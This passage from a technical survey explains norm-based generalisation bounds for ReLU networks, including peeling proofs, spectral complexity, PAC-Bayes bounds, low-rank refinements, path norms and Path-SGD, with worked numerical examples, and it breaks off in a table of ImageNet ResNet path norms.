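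Here $[t]_+ = \max(t, 0)$, and $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n^{\,\mathrm{lin}}$ is the complexity of linear predictors whose weights have $\ell_p$ norm at most 1. For $p=q=2$ and inputs of length at most $R$, the linear complexity is at most $R/\sqrt n$, so the bound becomes $2^{L-1}R\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F/\sqrt n$.

The bound does not depend on the width $H$ when $1/p+1/q\ge1$. This condition holds for the Frobenius norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and Bartlett's constraint. If the constraint instead limits the $\ell_2$ norm of each unit's weights ($p=2$, $q=\infty$), the bound contains a factor of $H^{(L-1)/2}$, which is 512 for a three-layer network with 512 units per hidden layer.

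### Peeling off one layer at a time

The proof removes the layers from the top down, and it is easiest to follow for the Frobenius norm. Write the network as $w\cdot\phi(g(x))$, where $w$ holds the output weights and $g(x)$ is the vector of inputs to the last hidden layer. The $w$ of a given length that best matches random signs $\sigma_i$ points in the direction of the vector $\sum_i\sigma_i\phi(g(x_i))$, so we can replace the output layer with its norm times the length of this vector.

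The vector has one entry for each unit in the last hidden layer. Let $w_j$ be the weights into unit $j$ and $f(x)$ the output of the layer below. Since $\phi(ct)=c\,\phi(t)$ for $c>0$, we can pull the length of $w_j$ out of the ReLU, and the squared length of the vector is

$$\sum_j\|w_j\|_2^2\,\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i\,\phi\big(\tfrac{w_j}{\|w_j\|_2}\cdot f(x_i)\big)\Big)^2.$$

The coefficients $\|w_j\|_2^2$ add up to the squared Frobenius norm of the layer. If that total is fixed, the sum is largest when all the weight goes to the unit with the largest bracket. A layer can therefore match random signs no better than a single unit of the same Frobenius norm, however wide it is. If each unit were constrained separately, all $H$ units could have the full norm at once, and the vector could be $\sqrt H$ times longer.

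Removing one ReLU now leaves a network with one layer fewer. The contraction lemma, a standard result on Rademacher complexity, lets us do this if we multiply the bound by 2. After $L-1$ rounds only a linear predictor remains, and the factors have multiplied to $2^{L-1}$.

The factor of 2 comes from the absolute value in the definition of Rademacher complexity, since the lemma without the absolute value has no such factor. Neyshabur and colleagues could avoid it for activation functions with $\phi(-t)=-\phi(t)$ and a limit on each unit's $\ell_1$ norm. The ReLU lacks this symmetry, and they gave an example with three data points in which adding a ReLU layer, with the norm held at 1, raises the complexity by a factor of 13/12. They concluded that this kind of induction cannot avoid exponential growth with depth.

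### What the class can memorise

A lower bound shows how much of the theorem is necessary. Its construction uses the $m=2^D$ points in $\{\pm1\}^D$. The first layer has one unit per point, with the point itself as the weight vector and a threshold that keeps the unit inactive on all the other points. Setting the output weights to the desired labels then produces any labelling with a margin of at least 1. For any depth of at least two layers, the product of the group norms is $m^{1/p+1/q}$, up to a factor polynomial in $D$.

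Networks whose layers have Frobenius norms with product $P$ can memorise arbitrary labels on roughly $P$ points, so a guarantee for the whole class needs at least about $P$ examples. By the upper bound, about $4^{L-1}P^2$ examples are enough. These two numbers are far apart, but both grow exponentially with depth if, for example, each layer has a Frobenius norm of 2.

When $1/p+1/q<1$ and the network has at least three layers, limiting the norm doesn't guarantee generalisation unless the width is also limited. For example, suppose we limit the $\ell_2$ norm of each unit's weights. We can replace a unit with $H$ identical copies and average them in the next layer with weights $1/H$. The function does not change, but the averaging unit's weight vector has length $1/\sqrt H$. With enough copies, we can fit any number of points while making the product of the layers' norms as small as we like.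 The same happens if we penalise the sum of $|w|^p$ over all weights for any $p>2$, so weight decay ($p=2$) is the weakest penalty of this kind that controls generalisation without a limit on width.

Neyshabur and colleagues also showed that $P$ is convex when $1/q\le(1-1/p)/(L-1)$, so its value for the average of two functions is never more than the larger of their two values. With three or more layers, only Bartlett's constraint, $p=1$ and $q=\infty$, satisfies this condition and also makes width irrelevant. For weight decay the condition holds only at two layers, which is consistent with Ongie and Parhi's later proof that the penalty it places on functions is not a norm in deeper networks.

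### From an exponential to a square root

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced the factor $2^{L-1}$ to the order of $\sqrt L$ with a small change to the peeling argument. Let $Z$ be the best match to a given set of signs, $Z=\sup_f\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)$. By Jensen's inequality, for any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E\,Z\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}.$$

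Golowich and colleagues peel the layers off inside the exponential. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the factors now accumulate inside the logarithm, where $2^L$ becomes $L\log 2$. The remaining terms involve only the inputs, and the total is at most

$$\frac{L\log2}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2}P^2\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2+P\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2}.$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ balances the first two terms. After division by $n$, the result is

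$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\;\le\;\frac{R\,\big(\sqrt{2L\log 2}+1\big)\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Layers | $2^{L-1}$ | $\sqrt{2L\log2}+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 50 | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | 9.3 |

Golowich and colleagues question whether complexity bounds should depend on depth. They consider networks with a single unit in every layer and positive weights after the first layer. However deep these networks are, they only compute functions of the form $\max(0,w\cdot x)$, so their complexity is that of a linear predictor, and a bound with a factor of $\sqrt L$ overstates it.

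The depth factor can be removed by comparing the product of the layers' Frobenius norms with the product of their spectral norms. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and the two are equal only for matrices of rank 1. If the ratio of the two products is bounded, then in a long enough run of layers, at least one must be close to rank 1. Replacing it by a matrix of exactly rank 1 changes the output only slightly. The rank-1 layer reduces its input to a single number, so all the layers above it together compute a function of one variable with limited slope. Such functions add little complexity however many layers produce them, so only the layers up to the rank-1 layer contribute to the depth factor.

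The resulting bound does not depend explicitly on depth, but it shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, because the proof approximates the network and can reduce the approximation error only by counting more layers. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4. Up to logarithmic factors, it is smaller than the bound with $\sqrt L$ only when $L$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, or about 224 layers for 50,000 examples. The bound also requires the product of the Frobenius norms to stay bounded as the network deepens, an assumption that Golowich and colleagues call "quite restrictive in practice".

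*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) recovered the $n^{-1/2}$ rate in most cases. Let $r_d$ be the product of the spectral norms of the first $d$ layers divided by the product of their Frobenius norms, with $r_0=1$. Sellke's bound replaces the factor of order $\sqrt L$ by $15\sqrt{r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{L-1}}$. If the spectral norm is half the Frobenius norm in every layer, the sum under the root stays below 2 at any depth. The sum grows with $L$ only when nearly all of the early layers are close to rank 1. Because the constant 15 is large, the new bound is smaller in this example only for networks with more than about 295 layers.

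### Why the product still grows

The product of the norms depends on depth implicitly, and this was always a bigger problem than the explicit dependence on depth. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product is at least $2^L$. Norms of that size are hard to avoid, because a matrix with $r$ singular values equal to 1 has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt r$. A network that passes $r$ independent signals through every layer without shrinking them therefore has a product of at least $r^{L/2}$. Ledent and colleagues estimate that the bound then requires on the order of $r^L$ examples, which is ten billion for ten signals and ten layers.

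Random initial weights are worse still. Kaiming initialisation, a common starting point for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of $2/H$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 units then has a Frobenius norm of about 32 before training begins, and the product of the norms of ten such layers is about $10^{15}$.

Golowich and colleagues proved that a class defined only by limits on the layers' Frobenius norms can have a Rademacher complexity of the order of $R\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F/\sqrt n$, so better proofs cannot remove the product from bounds that use only these norms. For more than one layer, the construction uses an activation that, unlike the ReLU, does not act on each coordinate separately. The spectral norm is smaller than the Frobenius norm, but limiting it alone adds a factor of $\sqrt H$ to the lower bound. A tighter bound therefore has to combine several norms of each matrix.

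### Spectral complexity

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiplied only the spectral norms and let the other norms enter through a sum over layers. For a ReLU network, their spectral complexity is

$$S=\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W_\ell\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|(W_\ell-M_\ell)^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_\ell\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

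Here $\|\cdot\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm, and $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The reference matrices $M_\ell$ must be fixed before seeing the data, and the simplest choice is zero. The first factor is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the network can magnify a change in its input.

Their theorem says that, with high probability and for every margin threshold $\gamma>0$ at once, the test error is at most the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus a term of the order of

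$$\frac{R\,S}{\gamma\sqrt n}$$

up to logarithms, plus a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The number of classes does not appear.

Suppose every layer is the $100\times100$ identity matrix and all reference matrices are zero. Each spectral norm is 1 and each $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ is 100, so $S=100\,L^{3/2}$, while the older product of Frobenius norms is $10^L$. The product is smaller than $S$ for two layers (100 against 283) but far larger for ten ($10^{10}$ against about 3,200). If the reference matrices are the identity instead, $S$ is zero. Bartlett and colleagues suggest this choice for residual networks, whose layers compute a correction to their input.

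The bound still depends on depth, though more mildly. Golowich and colleagues observe that the ratio inside the sum is at least 1 when the reference is zero, so $S$ is at least $L^{3/2}$ times the product of the spectral norms. Even if that product and $R/\gamma$ stay constant, the bound becomes trivial once the depth reaches the order of $n^{1/3}$, which is about 37 for 50,000 examples.

### How the proof covers a network

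The proof uses a cover instead of peeling off layers one at a time. A cover at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is a finite list of outputs on the training set such that every network in the class produces outputs within $\varepsilon$ of some entry. The length of the shortest such list measures the complexity of the class.

Bartlett and colleagues begin with a single layer. They write its weight matrix as a weighted sum of matrices with one non-zero entry each, and apply the lemma of Maurey that Bartlett used in 1996. For layer inputs of total size $\|X\|_F$, an average of about $k=(\|W^\top\|_{2,1}\|X\|_F/\varepsilon)^2$ of these simple matrices approximates the layer's output to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Up to scale, there are $2H^2$ simple matrices and so at most $(2H^2)^k$ such averages. The width $H$ enters the logarithm of this number only as $\log(2H^2)$. The bound uses $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ because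 covering the layer by its Frobenius norm would add a factor of the width.

An induction then extends the cover to the whole network. Replacing one layer by its approximation introduces an error, and each later layer can magnify the error by at most its spectral norm. This is why the product of spectral norms appears. The total error $\varepsilon$ must be divided among the layers, with a share $\alpha_\ell$ for each. Up to a common factor, the logarithm of the length of the list is

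$$\sum_\ell\frac{c_\ell^2}{\alpha_\ell^2},\qquad c_\ell=\frac{\|(W_\ell-M_\ell)^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_\ell\|_\sigma},\qquad\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell=1.$$

The sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to $c_\ell^{2/3}$, and it then equals $\big(\sum_\ell c_\ell^{2/3}\big)^3$. This explains the unusual exponents in $S$. Using reference matrices adds nothing to the sum, because shifting every entry of a list by a fixed amount does not change the list's length.

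The proof bounds Rademacher complexity by combining covers at many accuracies through a standard tool, Dudley's entropy integral. The logarithm of the size of the cover at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is of the order of $(\|X\|_FS/\varepsilon)^2$. Its square root is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so integrating over all scales contributes only a logarithm. Bartlett and colleagues then apply the result to a grid of possible norms and margins, as with the linear predictor, so that it holds for whatever weights training produces.

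They also proved that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks is at least a constant times the product of the spectral norms, so any upper bound on it must keep that factor. Their lower bound does not show that the sum over layers is necessary.

### The AlexNet experiments

Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, trained by plain SGD with a step size of 0.01. They switched off all regularisation, including weight decay and batch normalisation (which rescales the activations inside a network during training). As Zhang and colleagues had done, they used both true and random labels.

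On CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms grew with the generalisation gap during training, and it was much larger for random labels, where the gap was also larger. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights did not follow the gap in this way. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth, because the margins were growing too.

They then looked at the whole distribution of margins over the training set. The raw margins were similar for true and random labels, so a network can be just as confident about labels it has memorised. When they divided each margin by $S\|X\|_F/n$, the normalisation that the theorem suggests, the two cases separated clearly, with smaller margins for random labels. The other comparisons came out in a plausible order:

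- The normalised margins on MNIST, an easy task, were far larger than those on CIFAR-10.
- With random labels, MNIST had slightly smaller margins than CIFAR-10 with random labels.
- CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The network's test error on it was also large.

The normalised margin distribution settled during training while the weights continued to grow. This suggests that gradient descent has an implicit bias, in that training without a penalty heads towards a particular function even though the weights never converge. Adding weight decay did not visibly improve the margins.

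These results support using the measure to rank tasks by difficulty, but they are much weaker evidence for the bound itself, which Bartlett and colleagues did not use to compute a numerical guarantee for AlexNet. In their figures they replaced $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ with a slightly different norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and they report that this made a negligible difference. The experiments covered one architecture on a few datasets, so they cannot show how the measure behaves when the width, the optimiser or the number of examples changes. Later studies tested all of these. Bartlett and colleagues also note that they had no proof that SGD finds networks with large normalised margins.

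### Distance from initialisation

The reference matrices $M_\ell$ can be the network's random initial weights, since these do not depend on the training data. The sum over layers in the bound then grows with the distance that the weights move in training, and the size of the initial weights does not add to it.

A second proof of nearly the same bound makes the reason easier to see. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, published at a conference in 2018, used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomised predictor. One fixes a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data. After training, one adds random noise to the trained weights. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the noisy weights lies from the prior.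 If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and the prior has its centre at $M$, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_\ell\|W_\ell-M_\ell\|_F^2.$$

More noise makes the network cheaper to describe. But if the bound is to hold for the original network and not only the noisy one, the noise must not change any score by more than a quarter of the margin $\gamma$. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved that changing each layer by a matrix $U_\ell$, with a spectral norm of at most $1/L$ of the layer's own, changes the output by at most

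$$e\,R\,\Big(\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_\sigma\Big)\sum_\ell\frac{\|U_\ell\|_\sigma}{\|W_\ell\|_\sigma}.$$

A random $H\times H$ matrix with entries of size $s$ has a spectral norm of the order of $s\sqrt H$, up to logarithms. The largest tolerable $s$ is therefore proportional to $\gamma$ and shrinks with $L$, $\sqrt H$ and the product of the spectral norms. Inserting it into the divergence gives a term of the order of

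$$\frac{R\,L\sqrt H}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell\frac{\|W_\ell-M_\ell\|_F^2}{\|W_\ell\|_\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues has the prior centred at zero, and Bartlett and colleagues restate it with reference matrices. They show that it never improves on the final form of their own bound. Neyshabur and colleagues agree, but their proof is shorter. They also compared their bound with one that counts parameters. Even in the most favourable case, when $R/\gamma$ times the product of the spectral norms is about 1, their bound is smaller only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below $\sqrt{H/L}$ times its spectral norm. For ten layers of 512 units, the ratio of the two norms must be well below 7, and the largest possible ratio is about 23. They add that evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound numerically for a particular network gives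 much tighter results than either formula.

Measuring from the initial weights does not reduce the product of spectral norms. Under Kaiming initialisation, a wide square layer has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product for ten such layers is about 33,000 even if training does not change the weights.

The choice of norm for the distance also matters. Suppose training moves a layer by a Frobenius distance of 1, spread evenly over its $H$ units. Each unit then moves by $1/\sqrt H$, so the sum of these distances, which enters $S$, is $\sqrt H$, or 256 for a layer of 65,536 units. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) also objects that the gap between the two norms can be arbitrarily large. The peeling argument for the Frobenius norm does not carry over to distances, because it factors the length of a weight vector out of the ReLU, and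 the length of that vector's difference from another vector cannot be factored out.

### Low rank and single hidden layers

Recent refinements restrict the network in some way to get a tighter bound. Ledent and colleagues use the fact that deep networks tend to have weight matrices of approximately low rank. An $H \times H$ matrix of rank $r$ has only about $2Hr$ free parameters, so it should count as small even if its norm is large. Their bound measures each layer with a Schatten quasi-norm, which weight decay controls in deep linear networks, and allows any exponent $p$ between 0 and 2. As $p$ approaches 0, the product of the spectral norms drops out, and the number of examples needed is of order $HrL^2$. For larger $p$, the bound behaves more like the norm-based ones. It holds for all $p$ simultaneously, so one can choose the best $p$ for each layer after training.

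For a network with ten layers of 512 units and weight matrices of rank 10, $HrL^2$ is about 512,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the corresponding count for full matrices, $H^2L^2$, is about 26 million. If each layer has ten singular values equal to 1, the corresponding figure in the bound based on the product of Frobenius norms is $10^{10}$. With 50,000 examples, even the smallest of these figures gives a vacuous bound, since $\sqrt{512{,}000/50{,}000}\approx3.2$. Low rank is also hard to combine with distance from initialisation, because a random starting matrix has full rank, and subtracting it from a low-rank trained matrix leaves a difference of high rank.

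Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, restrict the depth instead. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, let $w_j$ be the weights into unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ their initial values and $v_j$ the output weight. Their bound on the generalisation gap is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{\|v\|_2}{n}\Big(\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\phi\big(w_j^{(0)}\cdot x_i\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\|_2,$$

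plus the usual sampling term. The first term is the cost of training output weights on top of the random initial units. The sum in the second term is a version of the path norm, taken over the distance each unit has moved.

This sum is never larger than the product of Frobenius norms $\|W-W^{(0)}\|_F\|v\|_2$, and it can be much smaller. If there are 65,536 units with output weights of 1/256 and only one unit moves, by a distance of 1, the product is 1 and the sum is 1/256. To avoid factoring norms out of the ReLU, Lei and Xie group the units by how far they have moved, with the distance doubling from one group to the next, and bound the complexity of each group separately. The method works for any activation function with bounded slope. For the ReLU, they also prove a lower bound in terms of the limits on the Frobenius norms of the two layers, which matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic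 factor.

Lei and Xie computed their bound for ReLU networks on two binary tasks: distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST (13,007 images), and airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The hidden layer had between 64 and 262,144 units for MNIST, and up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10. The largest MNIST network had about 268 million weights, or about 20,000 per training image. The sum over distances was far smaller than the same sum measured from zero. The bound was below 1 for heavily overparameterised networks and clearly improved on the earlier bounds they compared.

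A value below 1 is a modest threshold on these tasks, because random guessing between two classes of similar size has an error of about 0.5. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, so the networks did not have to fit every example. Without these limits, the weights could have moved further and the bound would have been larger. The proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer, which have no long product of norms to control.

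## The path norm and how to compute it, 2015 onward

The path norm comes from the 2015 work of Neyshabur and colleagues on group norms and applies to networks of any depth. A version of it appears in the bound of Lei and Xie. The path norm addresses a weakness of the products of layer norms in the previous section, which can take very different values for two networks that compute the same function.

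### The rescaling symmetry

The rescaling that weight decay exploits in two-layer networks works at any depth. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden ReLU unit by some $c>0$ and dividing all the weights out of it by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. The factor $c$ can be chosen separately for each hidden unit, so a network with 1,000 hidden units has a family of equivalent weight settings with 1,000 free parameters.

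Test error depends only on the function, so a good complexity measure should not vary within such a family. The Frobenius and spectral norms do. The path norm avoids the problem by measuring paths instead of layers. A path runs from an input to an output through one unit in each hidden layer. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the list that contains, for every path, the product of the weights along it. The $\ell_p$ path norm is the $\ell_p$ norm of this list:

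$$\|\pi(\theta)\|_p=\Big(\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{w\text{ on the path}}|w|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Every path through a rescaled unit contains exactly one weight into the unit and one weight out of it, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. All other paths contain no rescaled weights. The list $\pi(\theta)$ and its norms are therefore invariant.

### Computing it in one forward pass

The list is usually far too long to write down. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 4,000 units and 10 outputs has about 19 million weights but 125 billion paths. However, the sum over paths factorises layer by layer, so one pass through the network is enough:

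1. Replace every weight $w$ by $|w|^p$.
2. Feed the network an input whose coordinates are all 1.
3. Add up the outputs and take the $p$-th root.

After the replacement, every number in the network is non-negative, so the ReLUs change nothing. The value of each unit is then the sum, over all paths that reach it, of the product of $|w|^p$ along the path.

For example, suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has weights $(3,4)$ and $(0,2)$ into the hidden units and output weights $1$ and $-2$. For $p=1$, the hidden units have the values $3+4=7$ and $0+2=2$, and the output is $1\cdot7+2\cdot2=11$. For $p=2$, they have the values 25 and 4, and the output is $1\cdot25+4\cdot4=41$, so the path norm is $\sqrt{41}\approx6.4$.

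The table compares four weight settings that all compute the same function as this network. The last column is the largest sum of absolute weights into any hidden unit, multiplied by the sum of absolute weights into the output.

| Weights | $\ell_1$ path norm | $\ell_2$ path norm | Squared Frobenius norm (all weights) | Product of spectral norms | Product of largest $\ell_1$ row norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
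| Original | 11 | 6.4 | 34 | 11.8 | 21 |
| First unit scaled by 10 | 11 | 6.4 | 2,508 | 100 | 147 |
| Each unit balanced | 11 | 6.4 | 18 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Each hidden row scaled to $\ell_1$ norm 1 | 11 | 6.4 | 66.5 | 9.5 | 11 |

Balancing a unit means giving its input weights the same length as its output weight. The second unit is already balanced, with lengths 2 and 2. The first has lengths 5 and 1, which both become $\sqrt5$. The squared norm is then $5+5+4+4=18$, the smallest of any two-layer network that computes this function.

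Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, proved that the one-pass formula is false for networks with max-pooling unless each maximum is first replaced by a sum. If two paths of weight 1 meet at a max-pooling unit, for example, the uncorrected pass returns their maximum, 1, whereas the $\ell_1$ path norm is their sum, 2. Average pooling over four units has implicit weights of $1/4$, which must become $1/16$ when $p=2$. A bias term starts a path of its own, as if it were a weight from an extra input that always equals 1.

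The single pass gives only the norm. Some methods need the full list of path products or its derivatives, and *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (2026) still describes computing these as a problem for large networks.

### Sensitivity to the input

The $\ell_1$ path norm limits how much the output can change when the input changes. As long as the same units stay active, the network is linear in its input. The slope with respect to input $i$ is the sum of the path products over the active paths that start at $i$. If no input coordinate changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the output changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is at most $\varepsilon\|\pi\|_1$. A straight line between any two inputs crosses only finitely many regions of this kind, so adding up the pieces gives, for a network with one output,

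$$|f(x)-f(x')|\;\le\;\|\pi(\theta)\|_1\,\max_i|x_i-x'_i|.$$

The example network computes $\phi(3x_1+4x_2)-2\phi(2x_2)$. Its slopes are $(3,4)$ where only the first unit is active, $(0,-4)$ where only the second is, and $(3,0)$ where both are. The largest sum of absolute slopes is 7, so the path norm of 11 overstates the network's sensitivity. The path norm adds the absolute values of the contributions $+4$ and $-4$ from the two paths that start at $x_2$, although these contributions cancel when both units are active.

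A limit on a network's sensitivity does not by itself give a useful generalisation bound. Gonon and colleagues note that the generic bound for all functions of limited slope shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of input coordinates. For ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images of 150,528 numbers each, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.9999. The path norm also restricts how the network produces its slopes, and bounds based on it shrink like $n^{-1/2}$.

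### Comparison with products of layer norms

The forward pass also shows why the path norm never exceeds the corresponding product of layer norms. With absolute weights and an input of ones, the largest value after each layer is at most the largest value before it times the layer's largest row sum. For a single output, the $\ell_1$ path norm is therefore at most the product of the largest $\ell_1$ row norms, the quantity Bartlett limited in 1996. The same argument works for all other $p$ with $|w|^p$ in place of $|w|$.

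Rescaling can always make the product of row norms equal to the path norm. The rescaling goes through the hidden units from input to output, dividing the weights into each one by their $\ell_p$ norm and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Each hidden unit then has the value 1 in the forward pass, so the two quantities are equal, as in the last row of the table. The path norm is thus the smallest value the product takes over all rescalings.

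Without rescaling, the product can be arbitrarily larger than the path norm. Suppose one hidden unit has an input weight of $M$ and an output weight of 0, and another has an input weight of 0 and an output weight of $M$. The network computes the zero function and its path norm is 0, but the product is $M^2$.

The comparison holds only between matching norms. In the balanced row of the table, the $\ell_1$ path norm of 11 is larger than the spectral product of 8.5. The $\ell_1$ path norm measures sensitivity relative to the largest change in any input coordinate, while the spectral product measures it relative to the Euclidean length of the input change.

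Neyshabur and colleagues used this link to turn their group-norm theorem into the first path-norm bound. The Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks with $\ell_1$ path norm at most $r$ is at most

$$2^{L-1}\,r\,\frac{2X\sqrt{\log(2d)}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $X$ is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. With more than two layers there is no such guarantee for the $\ell_2$ path norm unless the width is limited, as with the $\ell_2$ norm of each unit's weights.

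They also found that any function has a tree-shaped network of minimal path norm, in which no hidden unit feeds more than one other unit. If a hidden unit feeds two units above it, we can replace it with two copies that feed one unit each. The non-zero path products stay the same, because each path through the original unit now runs through one of the copies. A path-norm penalty therefore does not favour networks that share features, although people often regard the reuse of features from lower layers as a main advantage of depth.

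### Training in the geometry of paths

Gradient descent is not invariant under the rescaling symmetry. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, computes $v\,\phi(ux)$, and receives the input $x=1$. Let the loss fall at rate 1 as the output rises, and let the step size be 1. Each weight's update then equals the other weight, so the smaller weight receives the larger update. From $u=v=1$, gradient descent moves both weights to 2, and the output becomes 4. From the equivalent setting $u=10$, $v=0.1$, it moves both weights to 10.1, and the output becomes about 102.

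The reason lies in how gradient descent measures distance. It takes the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given $\ell_2$ change in the weights. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, measured the change in the list of path products instead. If a single weight $w_e$ changes by $\Delta$, the squared $\ell_2$ length of the change in $\pi$ is $\gamma_e\Delta^2$, where

$$\gamma_e=\sum_{\text{paths through }e}\;\prod_{e'\neq e}w_{e'}^2.$$

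Minimising $\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_e}\Delta+\frac12\gamma_e\Delta^2$ over $\Delta$ gives the update

$$w_e\;\leftarrow\;w_e-\frac{\eta}{\gamma_e}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_e}.$$

This only approximates steepest descent, because it treats each weight as if the others were fixed, but it is exactly invariant to rescaling. In the example, $\gamma$ is $v^2$ for $u$ and $u^2$ for $v$. The weights move from $u=v=1$ to $u=v=2$, and from $u=10$, $v=0.1$ to $u=20$, $v=0.2$, so both networks now have an output of 4.

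Computing $\gamma_e$ for all weights takes one forward and one backward pass with squared weights, about as much work as processing one extra training example. With batches of 100 examples, this adds roughly 1% to the running time.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with SGD and AdaGrad, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with and without dropout. To create unbalanced starting points, they picked 2,000 hidden units at random and rescaled each by a random factor, typically around 10. SGD and AdaGrad did much worse from the unbalanced start, and in many cases their errors were too large to appear on the plots. The curves for Path-SGD were identical from both starting points.

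From a balanced start, Path-SGD often reached a given loss or error sooner than the other methods, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, although SGD generalised slightly better on CIFAR-100. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that the lower test errors might come from an implicit bias towards small path norms. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since the methods also differed in speed and the networks were small and fully connected.

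*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) adapts Path-SGD to recurrent networks, where one path can contain the same weight many times because the network applies the same weights at every time step. Neyshabur's thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), reports lower generalisation error with Path-SGD than with SGD for both fully connected and recurrent networks. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) derives Path-SGD and batch normalisation as special cases of a single framework.

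A more recent method, PathCond, keeps the ordinary optimiser but rescales the initial weights to make training better conditioned in the space of path products, with the aim of speeding it up (*Path-conditioned training*, 2026). The rescaling remains approximately valid for GELU and SiLU, smooth substitutes for the ReLU, and still speeds up training with them. The paper leaves combining PathCond with Adam and other adaptive optimisers for future work.

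### A bound for modern networks, tested on ImageNet

For eight years, path-norm theory covered only simple networks. The toolkit of Gonon and colleagues, published in 2024, extended it to biases, average and max-pooling, and skip connections, which add the output of one layer to a later one and so create paths of different lengths. This covers ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers. Their bound on the expected generalisation gap is

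$$\frac{4\Lambda X\,r}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{L\log\big((3+2P)K\big)+\log\Big(\tfrac{3+2P}{1+P}\,d\,k\Big)}.$$

Here $r$ is the largest $\ell_1$ path norm in the class, $L$ is the length of the longest path, $k$ is the number of outputs, and $X$ is the larger of 1 and the largest input coordinate. $\Lambda$ is the steepest slope of the loss, which is $\sqrt2$ for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. $P$ is the number of kinds of max-pooling, and $K$ is the largest number of units that any of them pools. In a network without pooling, $P=0$ and $K=1$.

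Depth enters the bound only through $\sqrt L$, whereas the 2015 bound had a factor of $2^{L-1}$. Barron and Klusowski had reached a similar dependence in 2019 for fully connected networks with one output. Gonon and colleagues' proof removes units inside an exponential, as Golowich and colleagues did with layers. The path norm limits only the network as a whole, so the weights into any one unit could be huge. Gonon and colleagues therefore first rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have $\ell_1$ norm 1, which changes neither the function nor the path norm.

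They then evaluated the bound on ResNets trained on 1,268,355 ImageNet images. The second column of the table gives everything in the bound except $\Lambda$ and the path norm.

| Network | Factor multiplying $\Lambda$ and the path norm | $\ell_1$ path norm | $\ell_2$ path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.088 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | $2.5\times10^{2}$ |
| ResNet34 | 0.11 | overflow | $1.1\times10^{2}$ |
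| ResNet50 | 0.14 | overflow | $2.0\times10^{8}$ |
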